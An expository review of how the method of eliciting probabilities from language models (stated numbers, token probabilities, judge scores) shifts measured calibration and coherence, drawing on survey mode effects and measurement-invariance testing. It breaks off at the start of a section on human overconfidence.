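# How the method of eliciting probabilities from a language model changes its measured rationality

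## What a model's credence is and how it is read

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and writes by drawing one token after another. Researchers often want to know how sure a model is of what it writes. Philosophers and statisticians call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a credence, and researchers attribute credences to models when they describe them as overconfident, inconsistent, stubborn or too ready to agree with users. Nobody can observe a credence directly, in a person or in a model, so researchers rely on a reading, which is the number that some method of asking and calculating returns. The choices behind a reading (the prompt, the answer scale, the surrounding text, the sampling, and the rule that turns output into a number) make up its elicitation protocol. Two protocols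 can return different readings for the same model and question, so a verdict on the model's rationality may depend on which protocol the researcher picked.

### One question, three readings

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) compares methods using the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Suppose a researcher puts this question to one model in three ways (the figures are invented). First, the researcher asks how confident the model is that he did, and it writes "95%", which is a verbalized credence of 0.95. Second, the researcher asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and looks up the probabilities that the model computes for the first token of its reply, which are 0.74 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "No". The share of "Yes" in the two together is 0.88, which is a logit-based credence. Third, the model answers freely, for example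 "That was David Fincher, I believe", and a second model reads the answer and scores the first model's confidence at 0.80, which is a judge-extracted credence.

Each of these numbers depends on small decisions along the way.

### Stated numbers

Researchers can elicit a verbalized credence by asking a model for its answer and probability together, or for the probability afterwards. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Their one-stage prompt asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Their two-stage prompt asks for the guess first and the probability in a second round. In other versions, the model gives two or four guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers keep the one with the highest probability.

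The scale may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, or it may consist of verbal phrases. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model chooses among ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Papers differ in how they convert phrases to numbers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses the midpoint of each phrase's range. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) spaces its phrases evenly between 0 and 1. Tian and colleagues used two conversions. One was based on what 123 survey respondents took such phrases to mean. The other was based on how often the model was right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions.

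The last step is to parse the model's reply into a number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a program finds the final "Confidence:" in the output, takes the integer after it and divides by 100. Researchers usually discard replies that do not fit the expected pattern, which can shrink a sample considerably. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) kept only the cases in which all 16 of a model's replies parsed. On questions about a game of hidden roles, this left over 95% of cases for seven of the nine models, but 63% for Llama 3.1 70B.

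### Token probabilities

Before it produces probabilities, a model gives every token $k$ a raw score, the logit $x_k$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. If the only candidates are "Yes", "No" and "Probably", with logits of 3, 1 and 1.5, then at $T=1$ their probabilities are 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16. At $T=2$ they flatten to 0.54, 0.20 and 0.26.

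Tokens are pieces of text, though, and a credence concerns a proposition, so the researcher needs a rule for getting from one to the other. Keeling and Street call such rules bridge principles and find fault with each one they examine. The simplest equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", 0.74 here, and so ignores "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens repairs that, but some probability always goes to tokens that answer nothing ("triangle" is one of their examples), so affirmation and denial together fall short of 1. The normalised rule therefore divides by the total for both:

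$$cr(X) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

where each term covers the token and its synonyms. This gives the 0.88 of the example, and 0.73 at the higher temperature. It also throws away "Probably", which is a perfectly sensible attitude to the question. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to merge a probability on "Yes" with a probability on "Probably" into one figure.

Open questions need a different method because the answer runs over several tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities would penalise long answers, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes their geometric mean, the length-normalised likelihood. If "David" has probability 0.9 and "Fincher" after it has 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. This score measures how likely one wording is, so, as Kim and Kang point out, it need not be the probability that the answer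 is correct. For example, a model that correctly names the first American president may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

The second of those wordings comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper's own method, P(True), avoids the problem. The researcher samples an answer, puts it in a new prompt as a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the probability of "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 0.5 for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks, first showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped. Many companies do not release token probabilities. Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question, so their "probabilities" are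 frequencies in steps of a tenth.

### A second model as judge

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judge model such as GPT-4o read another model's reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They regard both token probabilities and self-reports as unreliable measures of a model's belief, and they argue that users respond to what the text expresses. The judge scores the opening of the output to get the prior belief and the end to get the posterior.

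Judge prompts differ in what they measure. In one prompt from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the judge scores how confident a sentence's tone is from 0 to 100, without using outside knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), the judge first extracts an assertion and then estimates the probability that it is true, given only the question and the response. The sentence "The odds are exactly even" could score high under the first prompt and 0.5 under the second. The 2025 paper also includes a version of the second prompt in which a reply that dodges the question is recorded as an empty assertion with a score of 1.0, so an analyst who doesn't remove these replies will count evasion as certainty.

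Researchers validate judge scores by checking them against how readers interpret words. In the 2024 work, the scores agreed overall with human ratings, and in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), the judge ranked "almost certain" above "unlikely". Neither check tests whether the scores reflect the process that produced the text.

Researchers also use three other methods. In repeated sampling, they ask a model the same question many times and take the share of replies that give a particular answer as its credence in that answer, so 95 replies of "David Fincher" in 100 give 0.95. They also train probes, which are small separate models that predict from the first model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Finally, they can offer the model bets or decisions and infer the credence that would make sense of its choices. *When Agents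 Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this last method to check stated probabilities.

### Calibration, coherence and updating

Readings are well calibrated when they match frequencies: of the answers at 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

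$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

If a model answers five questions with 0.9 confidence and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0. The ECE is their average, 0.15, because the groups are the same size.

Readings can have a low ECE without helping a user decide which answers to trust. Replacing all ten readings with 0.6, for example, lowers the ECE to zero but gives every answer the same reading. Researchers therefore also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reading than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.5, the level of chance, both before and after the replacement. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so halving every reading leaves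 it unchanged. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the reading and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both level and order. Lower scores are better. The original readings score 0.285 and the flat ones 0.24, while a constant 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest report has the best expected score.

Measures with the same or similar names can be calculated differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into each of ten bins, while Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width. The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues tracks accuracy as the system answers a larger share of the questions, so it is a different quantity from AUROC.

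Their results show how much the protocol alone can change ECE. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the stated confidence of gpt-3.5-turbo had an ECE of 0.234 when they requested the answer and number together, 0.340 when they asked for the number afterwards, and 0.065 when they asked for four guesses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the confidence the same model expressed in words had an ECE of 0.306 under the survey conversion and 0.125 under the conversion fitted to accuracy. Both TruthfulQA figures come from the same prompt and differ only in the table that converts phrases to numbers. Fitting that table to accuracy lowers ECE almost by design.

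A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, whatever turns out to be true. Readings of 0.7 for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and 0.4 for "it is odd" are incoherent because they sum to 1.1. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent, even if they are unreasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), who use the stars example in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that a researcher can test coherence without knowing the answer. They also require rewordings to get the same credence, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Some methods guarantee part of this coherence. Under the normalised rule, the shares of "Yes" and "No" sum to 1 by arithmetic for any model, so testing whether the model itself is coherent requires separate questions about "even" and "odd".

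Bayes' rule governs change. On learning evidence $E$, credence in a hypothesis $H$ should become

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If the credence in $H$ starts at 0.4, and the evidence turns up 60% of the time when $H$ is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the overall probability of the evidence is 0.36. The credence rises to 0.67 if the evidence turns up and drops to 0.25 if it does not.

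The average of those two results, weighted by their chances of 0.36 and 0.64, is 0.40, the same as the starting credence. This is the martingale property: a Bayesian's expected future credence equals the present one. He and colleagues write it as $E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$, where $\Delta b$ is the change in belief. Anyone who can foresee that the evidence will raise their credence should have raised it already, so He and colleagues treat predictable movement as a departure from Bayesian rationality. But the expectation is calculated from the agent's own credences, which may be wrong. An agent that puts 0.9 on claims of which 60% are true will, on average, lower its credence as it learns which claims are true, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A test across many real questions therefore detects bad starting credences as well as bad updating.

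### Whether one credence lies behind the readings

All of these standards assume that the model has credences. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean this literally, since those who want honest models care whether a stated 80% reflects the model's own state or merely imitates a well-calibrated person. They consider it plausible but unproven that models have such states. Their most damaging claim is that even if models do have credences, current techniques may fail to track them.

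They note that a stated number is one random draw from several the model could have produced. The spread of repeated answers depends on the user's settings. A low temperature, or sampling only from the few most likely tokens, will make almost any model look consistent. They accept that a temperature of 1 and unrestricted sampling would remove this distortion, but they find no account of why a credence should show up in answer frequencies. Token probabilities face the problem with bridge principles, and they also change when the question becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?".

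Evidence supports the worry about settings. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that changing the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. The objection to stated numbers is weaker. Because replies are sampled at random, a single one can't establish a model's credence, but the noise averages out over many replies, and Keeling and Street accept that people's reports also vary around their credences.

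Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues also provide evidence that a definite process produces the stated number. They recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations just after it had given a low-confidence answer, and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and the written answer stayed the same. The experiments also provide evidence against the idea that stated and token-based readings measure the same quantity. Six measures built from token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations just after the answer explained 38.0%.

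On Keeling and Street's view, when two methods disagree, at least one and perhaps both are wrong about the credence. Better calibration does not show which method is right, because an imitator can also be well calibrated.

Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the model. Economists elicit credences from people with bets and payments, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, on the other hand, inspect and alter every internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

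- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and survives rewording.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing output, so that changing it changes what the model writes in the way that a changed belief would.

None of the four conditions is enough on its own. An earlier team's probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A representation of what most Westerners believe, rather than what the model believes, can also be coherent. None of the conditions concerns updating. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires any particular pattern of change over time,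 so on their account a model could violate the martingale property and still have beliefs.

A disagreement between methods is then a reason to ask which reading, if either, reflects a representation that meets the conditions. If no representation meets them, they think talk of the model's beliefs loses most of its value. The proposal is hard to apply because it requires access to the model's internals and, as they acknowledge, nobody yet has comprehensive tests of whether a model uses a given representation.

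Other researchers, such as He and colleagues, leave aside whether models believe things as people do, and say that they use "belief" loosely, for what the output expresses. On this view, it is not a problem if two ways of measuring a model's credence disagree. A model can be overconfident in its stated numbers and underconfident in its token probabilities, and both are facts about its behaviour. It would be a mistake to report either result as true of the model in general, without naming the measure.

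Smolin and Wilder also study only behaviour, but they ask whether one hidden number per case can predict many outputs. They collected 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three domains (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments). The responses were one stated probability, two judgments of likelihood in five ordered categories and 13 decisions. For highly capable models, a belief inferred from some of the responses ranked the others correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, and in the best models the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. Weak models did much worse. This is the best evidence so far that something like a single credence is a useful description, at least for strong models facing yes-or-no questions. The 16 responses include no token probabilities or judge's scores, so the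 study does not cover all the methods. Its statistical model also ties the scale of the hidden number to the stated probability, so the result is stronger evidence that stated numbers are informative than that their exact level is right.

When a model reasons before giving a probability, it is unclear whether the answer reflects the model's credence or the particular chain of thought. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for a probability repeatedly after each chain of thought. About half of the variation in the answers was between chains, so a probability taken after a single chain partly reflects that chain.

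If a hidden credence of this kind exists, each method measures it with some noise. Two methods that give different probabilities but rank the questions in the same order may be measuring one quantity on two scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Survey researchers formally test this possibility under the name measurement invariance. If the methods rank the questions differently, by more than noise would explain, no conversion between scales can reconcile them.

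## Testing whether two ways of asking measure the same thing

Survey researchers met this problem when some of their results changed after they moved from telephone interviews to web forms. They call a difference in answers caused by the way of asking a "mode effect". Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* describes an experiment that measured these effects. In the summer of 2014, the American polling organisation asked 3,003 members of its panel the same 60 questions by telephone or on the web, with the mode assigned at random.

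Answers given by telephone and on the web differed by 5.5 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 18 points, was on family life, with which 62% of people on the telephone said they were "very satisfied", against 44% on the web. Pew attributes this to people presenting themselves in a better light when they talk to an interviewer. Answers to some other questions, such as those on religious affiliation and personal happiness, did not differ significantly.

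A mode effect distorts comparisons between groups when it shifts some groups' answers more than others', as it often did here. Pew asked whether people had gone without seeing a doctor in the past year because of the cost. On the telephone, 21% of white and 23% of non-white respondents said yes. On the web, 22% and 40% did, so the gap was 18 points instead of 2. Pew could not tell which set of answers was closer to the truth, although earlier research on questions with checkable answers generally found that people answered more accurately on forms they filled in themselves.

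Two modes can also give different results because different people respond (selection), rather than because the same people would answer differently (measurement). Among daily internet users in the Pew experiment, 36% of the web group and 28% of the telephone group said they were online constantly. Pew had assigned people to the modes at random, but willingness to take part depended on the mode, and the web group ended up with more heavy users of social media (40% against 30%). When Pew compared people with similar habits, the gap fell from 8 points to 5, so selection accounted for about 3 points and measurement for the rest.

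A researcher can ask the same language model every question in both ways, using separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other. Missing readings can still bias the comparison through selection. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) found that parsing failed on 18.8% of the replies with a correct answer and 10.1% of those with a wrong one. Discarding the failures makes a model look less accurate than it was, and so more overconfident. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers. When each measure was scored on all the questions for which it was available, the calibration errors (ECE) were 0.036 and 0.043 respectively, too close to tell apart. On the 842 questions for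 which every measure was available, they were 0.037 and 0.070.

### Offset, slope and noise

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of psychological traits, usually start from a simple equation. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the answer to a test question as an offset, plus a slope times the trait, plus noise. For credences, this becomes

$$r = a + b\,c + e$$

where $r$ is the reading, $c$ the credence, $a$ the offset, $b$ the slope and $e$ random noise that averages zero. Under a method with an offset of 0.2 and a slope of 0.6, credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce average readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An ideal method has an offset of 0 and a slope of 1.

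Analysts cannot tell from a single reading how much of it is offset and how much is credence, so they use several questions about the same construct, such as several wordings of one proposition. They choose one question as a marker and set its offset to 0 and its slope to 1. Every other offset and slope is relative to the marker, and the procedure does not show whether the marker itself is on the right scale.

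Measurement invariance means that the equation works the same way in every group. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith, the distribution of readings for a given value of the construct doesn't depend on the group $g$:

$$F(r \mid c, g) = F(r \mid c)$$

The groups can be countries, survey modes or language models. Analysts usually test the condition in steps. They fit a series of statistical models, each stricter than the last, and check whether each added restriction makes the fit significantly worse. Hox, De Leeuw and Zijlmans (2015) describe the usual sequence in *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys*.

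| Level | What is the same in every group | Test | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which construct | Fit the same structure to each group, leaving offsets and slopes free | None in numbers; the scores can count as measures of a similar construct |
| Metric | The slopes as well | Force the slopes to be equal and check the fit | Relationships, such as how strongly the construct predicts something else |
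| Scalar | The offsets as well | Force the offsets to be equal too and check the fit | Averages |

If answers fall into a few ordered categories, such as verbal phrases, the cut-off points between categories replace the offsets. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for cut-off points.

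*Internal consistency and measurement equivalence of the cannabis screening questions* gives an example of failure at the metric level. It compared 150 people who answered on paper with 1,366 who answered on the web. The slope for how often a person had used cannabis was 0.92 on paper and 0.51 on the web, while the slope for failing to do what was expected of them was 0.24 on paper and 0.67 on the web. On paper, frequency of use was much more closely tied to the construct than failing to do what was expected, but on the web it was somewhat less closely tied, so the same total score didn't mean the same thing in the two modes.

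Even well-established scales often fail this test. Hox and colleagues tested 14 of them in a Dutch family survey whose respondents had answered on the web, by telephone or in person. Only one scale reached full scalar invariance at first, but three did after the researchers adjusted for demographics and for answers in an earlier round. The scale for parental obligations went from configural to scalar invariance, so its apparent difference in measurement was largely due to who had chosen each mode. A scale about dividing housework reached only configural invariance even after adjustment, although its slopes in any two modes correlated above 0.99. With a sample of around 4,000, the test can reject invariance because of small differences, so an analyst still has to judge whether they are large enough to matter.

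The scalar test also cannot detect when one mode raises the answers to every question by the same amount. The rise looks like a higher level of the construct in one group. Hox and colleagues therefore also compare the averages across modes. Their scale on parenthood passed the scalar test but still had different averages. Among people, such a result may reflect a real difference between the groups. When one model answers the same questions under two methods, a difference in averages must come from the method, unless the change of prompt has altered the credence itself.

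### Correlation and level

Researchers often compare methods only by correlating their scores. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists the criteria for reading it. Scores for the same trait should correlate well across methods (convergent validity), and these correlations should be higher than those between different traits, even when a single method measured both (discriminant validity).

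Suppose a researcher asks a model several hundred questions and, for each one, asks how likely its answer is to be right and how many people would know the answer. The researcher gets each estimate in two ways, from the model's written reply and from its token probabilities. If the two written estimates correlate at 0.8, but the written and token-based estimates of being right correlate at only 0.4, then the written estimates probably depend more on the format than on what was asked.

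*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used the design on two personality questionnaires. It required correlations for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by more than 0.40 on average. Because both instruments are questionnaires, agreement between them could come partly from the shared format. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) added ratings of 2,500 responses that the models gave to behavioural prompts, a method less similar to a questionnaire. It relied mainly on human raters, because a language model acting as judge might share biases with the models it rates. This concern also applies to credences that a judge model extracts.

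Two methods can correlate perfectly and still give different probabilities. Readings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 correlate perfectly with readings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, because correlation ignores both offset and slope. A high correlation may also come mostly from the mixture of questions. For example, both methods may give lower probabilities for competition mathematics than for trivia, even if their readings don't match on any particular trivia question. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence and the output of a probe correlated at 0.086, which rose to 0.83 after recalibration within each combination of model and question set. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

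An offset can change which model appears better calibrated on average. In an invented example, models A and B have mean credences of 0.60 and 0.65, both are right 62% of the time, and all slopes are 1. Logit-based readings have no offset, so A's mean reading is closer to its accuracy. Verbalized readings add 0.15 for A and 0.02 for B, which raises the means to 0.75 and 0.67 and puts B closer.

| Model | Accuracy | Logit-based mean | Difference from accuracy | Verbalized mean | Difference from accuracy |
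|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.75 | +0.13 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.65 | +0.03 | 0.67 | +0.05 |

On the logit-based readings, A is slightly underconfident and B slightly overconfident. On the verbalized readings, both are overconfident, A clearly more so. Yet within each model, the two methods correlate perfectly apart from noise, so a high correlation isn't enough to show that the methods are interchangeable. Because metric invariance holds, researchers can safely compare how strongly each model's confidence responds to, say, the difficulty of a question, but they can't safely compare the models' average verbalized confidence, because the offsets differ.

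### Why equal scales are not enough

Now suppose verbalized readings are 0.15 too high for both models. Scalar invariance holds between A and B, and the verbalized means of 0.75 and 0.80 correctly show that B is more confident by 0.05. But A still appears overconfident by 0.13, when its mean credence is actually 0.02 below its accuracy.

A difference in zero point or unit between two ways of asking would hardly matter for a trait like extraversion. Extraversion has no natural zero or unit, so researchers only need to measure everyone on the same scale. Probability has both, and the norms of rationality depend on them. For example, for claims that are true 80% of the time, only a credence of 0.8 is calibrated.

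The results of coherence tests also depend on the elicitation method. If a perfectly coherent model is measured with the method that has an offset of 0.2 and a slope of 0.6, credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation become readings of 0.74 and 0.26, which still sum to 1. But with three mutually exclusive options, one of which must be true, the readings sum to $3 \times 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2$, and the model looks incoherent. In general, with offset $a$ and slope $b$, the readings for $n$ such options sum to $na + b$, so a method can pass the simplest check, which uses only a claim and its negation, and still be on the wrong scale.

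The same method makes a correct update look too small. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the credence rose from 0.40 to 0.67, but the method would return 0.44 and 0.60 instead. Applying Bayes' rule to 0.44 with the same evidence gives 0.70, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the model had underreacted.

The martingale property is less fragile. If the offset and slope stay the same before and after the evidence, the expected change in the reading is the slope times the expected change in credence, so if the expected change in credence is zero, the expected change in the reading is too. Noise is more of a problem, because a prior reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which looks like a predictable change in credence.

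To fix the scale, researchers need questions for which they independently know the right credence. Games of chance are more promising for this than observed frequencies. If a prompt states that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that has understood the prompt should have a credence of 0.7 in heads. With observed frequencies, the model may really be miscalibrated, and adjusting the scale until the readings match the frequencies would remove the miscalibration that the study is meant to measure.

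In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, although adjusting the temperature reduced the error. When the model wrote out the distribution or produced a sequence of 30 flips, the results matched the bias much more closely. This counts against reading the token probabilities as a credence in heads. A model that always writes "heads" for a coin with a 70% chance of heads may still know the bias, so the result doesn't show that the model's credence was wrong.

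### Simulated survey answers

In their main experiment, Meister and colleagues asked models to predict the distribution of opinion survey answers within groups such as Democrats or women. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The table gives the errors of three models, averaged over three sets of questions.

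| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling | Written distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.229 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo does best and GPT-4 worst on token probabilities, but the order reverses on written distributions. On raw token probabilities, all three models also score worse than they would by giving every answer equal probability, which scores 0.363. The reversal in the invented example can therefore happen with real models and data, although the probabilities here are forecasts about a group of people, not the model's confidence in its own answer.

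Temperature scaling halves GPT-4's error, which suggests that much of the error came from token probabilities that were too concentrated on a few answers. The same correction hardly helps Llama 3 70B, so a conversion that works for one model may not work for another.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written distributions because they performed better in this comparison. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to predict surveys, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure the model's credence. The comparison scored methods on how closely they matched human answers, and a method can do that well without measuring anything about the model's own state.

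### Personality and attitude tests

Most invariance tests on language models concern personality. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire that about a million people had taken online. Some items are worded in opposite directions, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", and the models tended to agree with both. The researchers scored this tendency on the questionnaire's five-point scale, where people average close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is within the range of human variation but higher than 89% of people.

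In the equation, a tendency to agree is an offset unrelated to the trait. A model that is biased towards "yes" would likewise have high measured credences for both a claim and its negation.

The researchers then had each model answer a second questionnaire 100 times in each of several set-ups, some with assigned personas. Human answers to this questionnaire fall into five clusters, one for each of the "Big Five" traits. None of the models reproduced these clusters in any set-up, so they failed at the configural level, which is tested before slopes and offsets.

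The models in that study are old, and a later test had better results. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, had GPT-4o mini answer questionnaires as simulated British residents and compared the results with those of about 300 real people in each of four studies. Configural and metric invariance held consistently, and scalar invariance held for the two scales they had developed from simulated answers, but the spread of scores differed markedly between simulated and real respondents. Invariance can evidently hold for language models in some settings, but these studies tested it between real and simulated people, and the construct was a simulated person's attitude.

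*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects testing for invariance, arguing that invariance is hard to achieve even between human populations and is therefore irrelevant as a sign of what a model can do. Hox and colleagues' results support the claim that it is hard to achieve. The objection is a good reason not to treat invariance as a mark of human-likeness, but it gives no reason to trust a comparison of averages when invariance fails, whether the groups are people or models.

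Assuming invariance between two language models is no safer than assuming it between models and people. Sühr and colleagues point out in *Position* that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its average score without making it generally more intelligent. Similarly, training a model to state its confidence in a particular style could change the offset of its verbalized readings while leaving its token probabilities largely unchanged.

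In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and checked the scores against the models' behaviour. The tests appeared to have convergent validity, since their scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. The correlations were 0.47 between sexism and racism, 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism, and −0.37 between concern for fairness and hostile sexism.

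The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so the models that behaved worst tended to get the most favourable scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

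Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not. If so, safety training could account for some of the correlation between the questionnaires. The behavioural measures are flawed too (word counts are a crude guide to sexism), and the sample is small, so the mismatch does not prove that the problem lies only in the questionnaires. The questionnaire scores also depended on format. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on sexism.

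### Tests on credences

Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) for their confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the choice format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. Before collecting the data, they decided that the formats would need a rank correlation of at least 0.60 to count as measuring one stable property. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

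Under this scoring rule, a model with a credence of $p$ has an expected score of $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ for answering, which is positive whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model with a credence of 0.9 should therefore always answer. Yet when the models had stated 90 or more, they still passed 27% of the time. Either the stated numbers did not reflect the credences that guided the models' choices, or the models were not choosing to maximise their expected score.

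Another explanation for the low correlations is that about 87% of the stated numbers were 90 or higher, and numbers that vary so little cannot correlate strongly with anything. Cacioli found the same clustering in seven small models, where on average 92% of the stated numbers were 95 or higher. Ghosh and colleagues had also tested two of those models.

When Cacioli replaced the numbers with ten verbal phrases, five of the seven models' accuracy on the trivia questions fell from at least 59% to between 0.2% and 4.2%. This is a mode effect on the answers themselves, so the two sets of readings no longer concern the same propositions, and no conversion between scales could make them comparable. Cacioli concludes that validity is a property of a particular combination of model, prompt and task, and doesn't carry over to other combinations. Both studies used small models, and their results may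 not extend to frontier models, since Smolin and Wilder found much better agreement in highly capable ones.

No published study appears to have run the full sequence of configural, metric and scalar invariance tests on language models' credences across several elicitation methods. The closest work is Smolin and Wilder's latent-belief model, which gives each yes-or-no prompt its own offset and slope but ties the scale to the stated probability without testing that scale.

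Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis, the usual tool for testing whether two methods measure the same thing, because nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. A full test is still feasible for credences, because propositions can take the place of respondents. A researcher could word several hundred propositions in several ways each, then measure one model's credence in every wording from its statements, its token probabilities and a judge's scores. The next step would be to test whether the slopes and offsets are equal across methods within that model, and then across models. Some propositions would have to be about coins, dice or urns with stated odds. Without them, the test could show that all the methods share a scale, but not that it is the scale of probability.

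## Human overconfidence that changes with the response format

Overconfidence is one of the best-known findings about human judgment, and in the 1990s psychologists argued over whether it depended on how they asked people for probabilities. They usually measured overconfidence as average stated confidence minus the share of answers that were right.

A typical question asks whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. In the half-range format, the person picks an answer and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%, since anyone less than 50% sure should have picked the other country. In the full-range format, the person gives a probability from 0% to 100% that a single statement is true, such as that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants. In the interval format, the person gives the smallest range that they are, say, 90% certain contains Burma's population. If all the answers came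 from one set of beliefs, the three formats should lead to the same conclusion about whether the person is overconfident.

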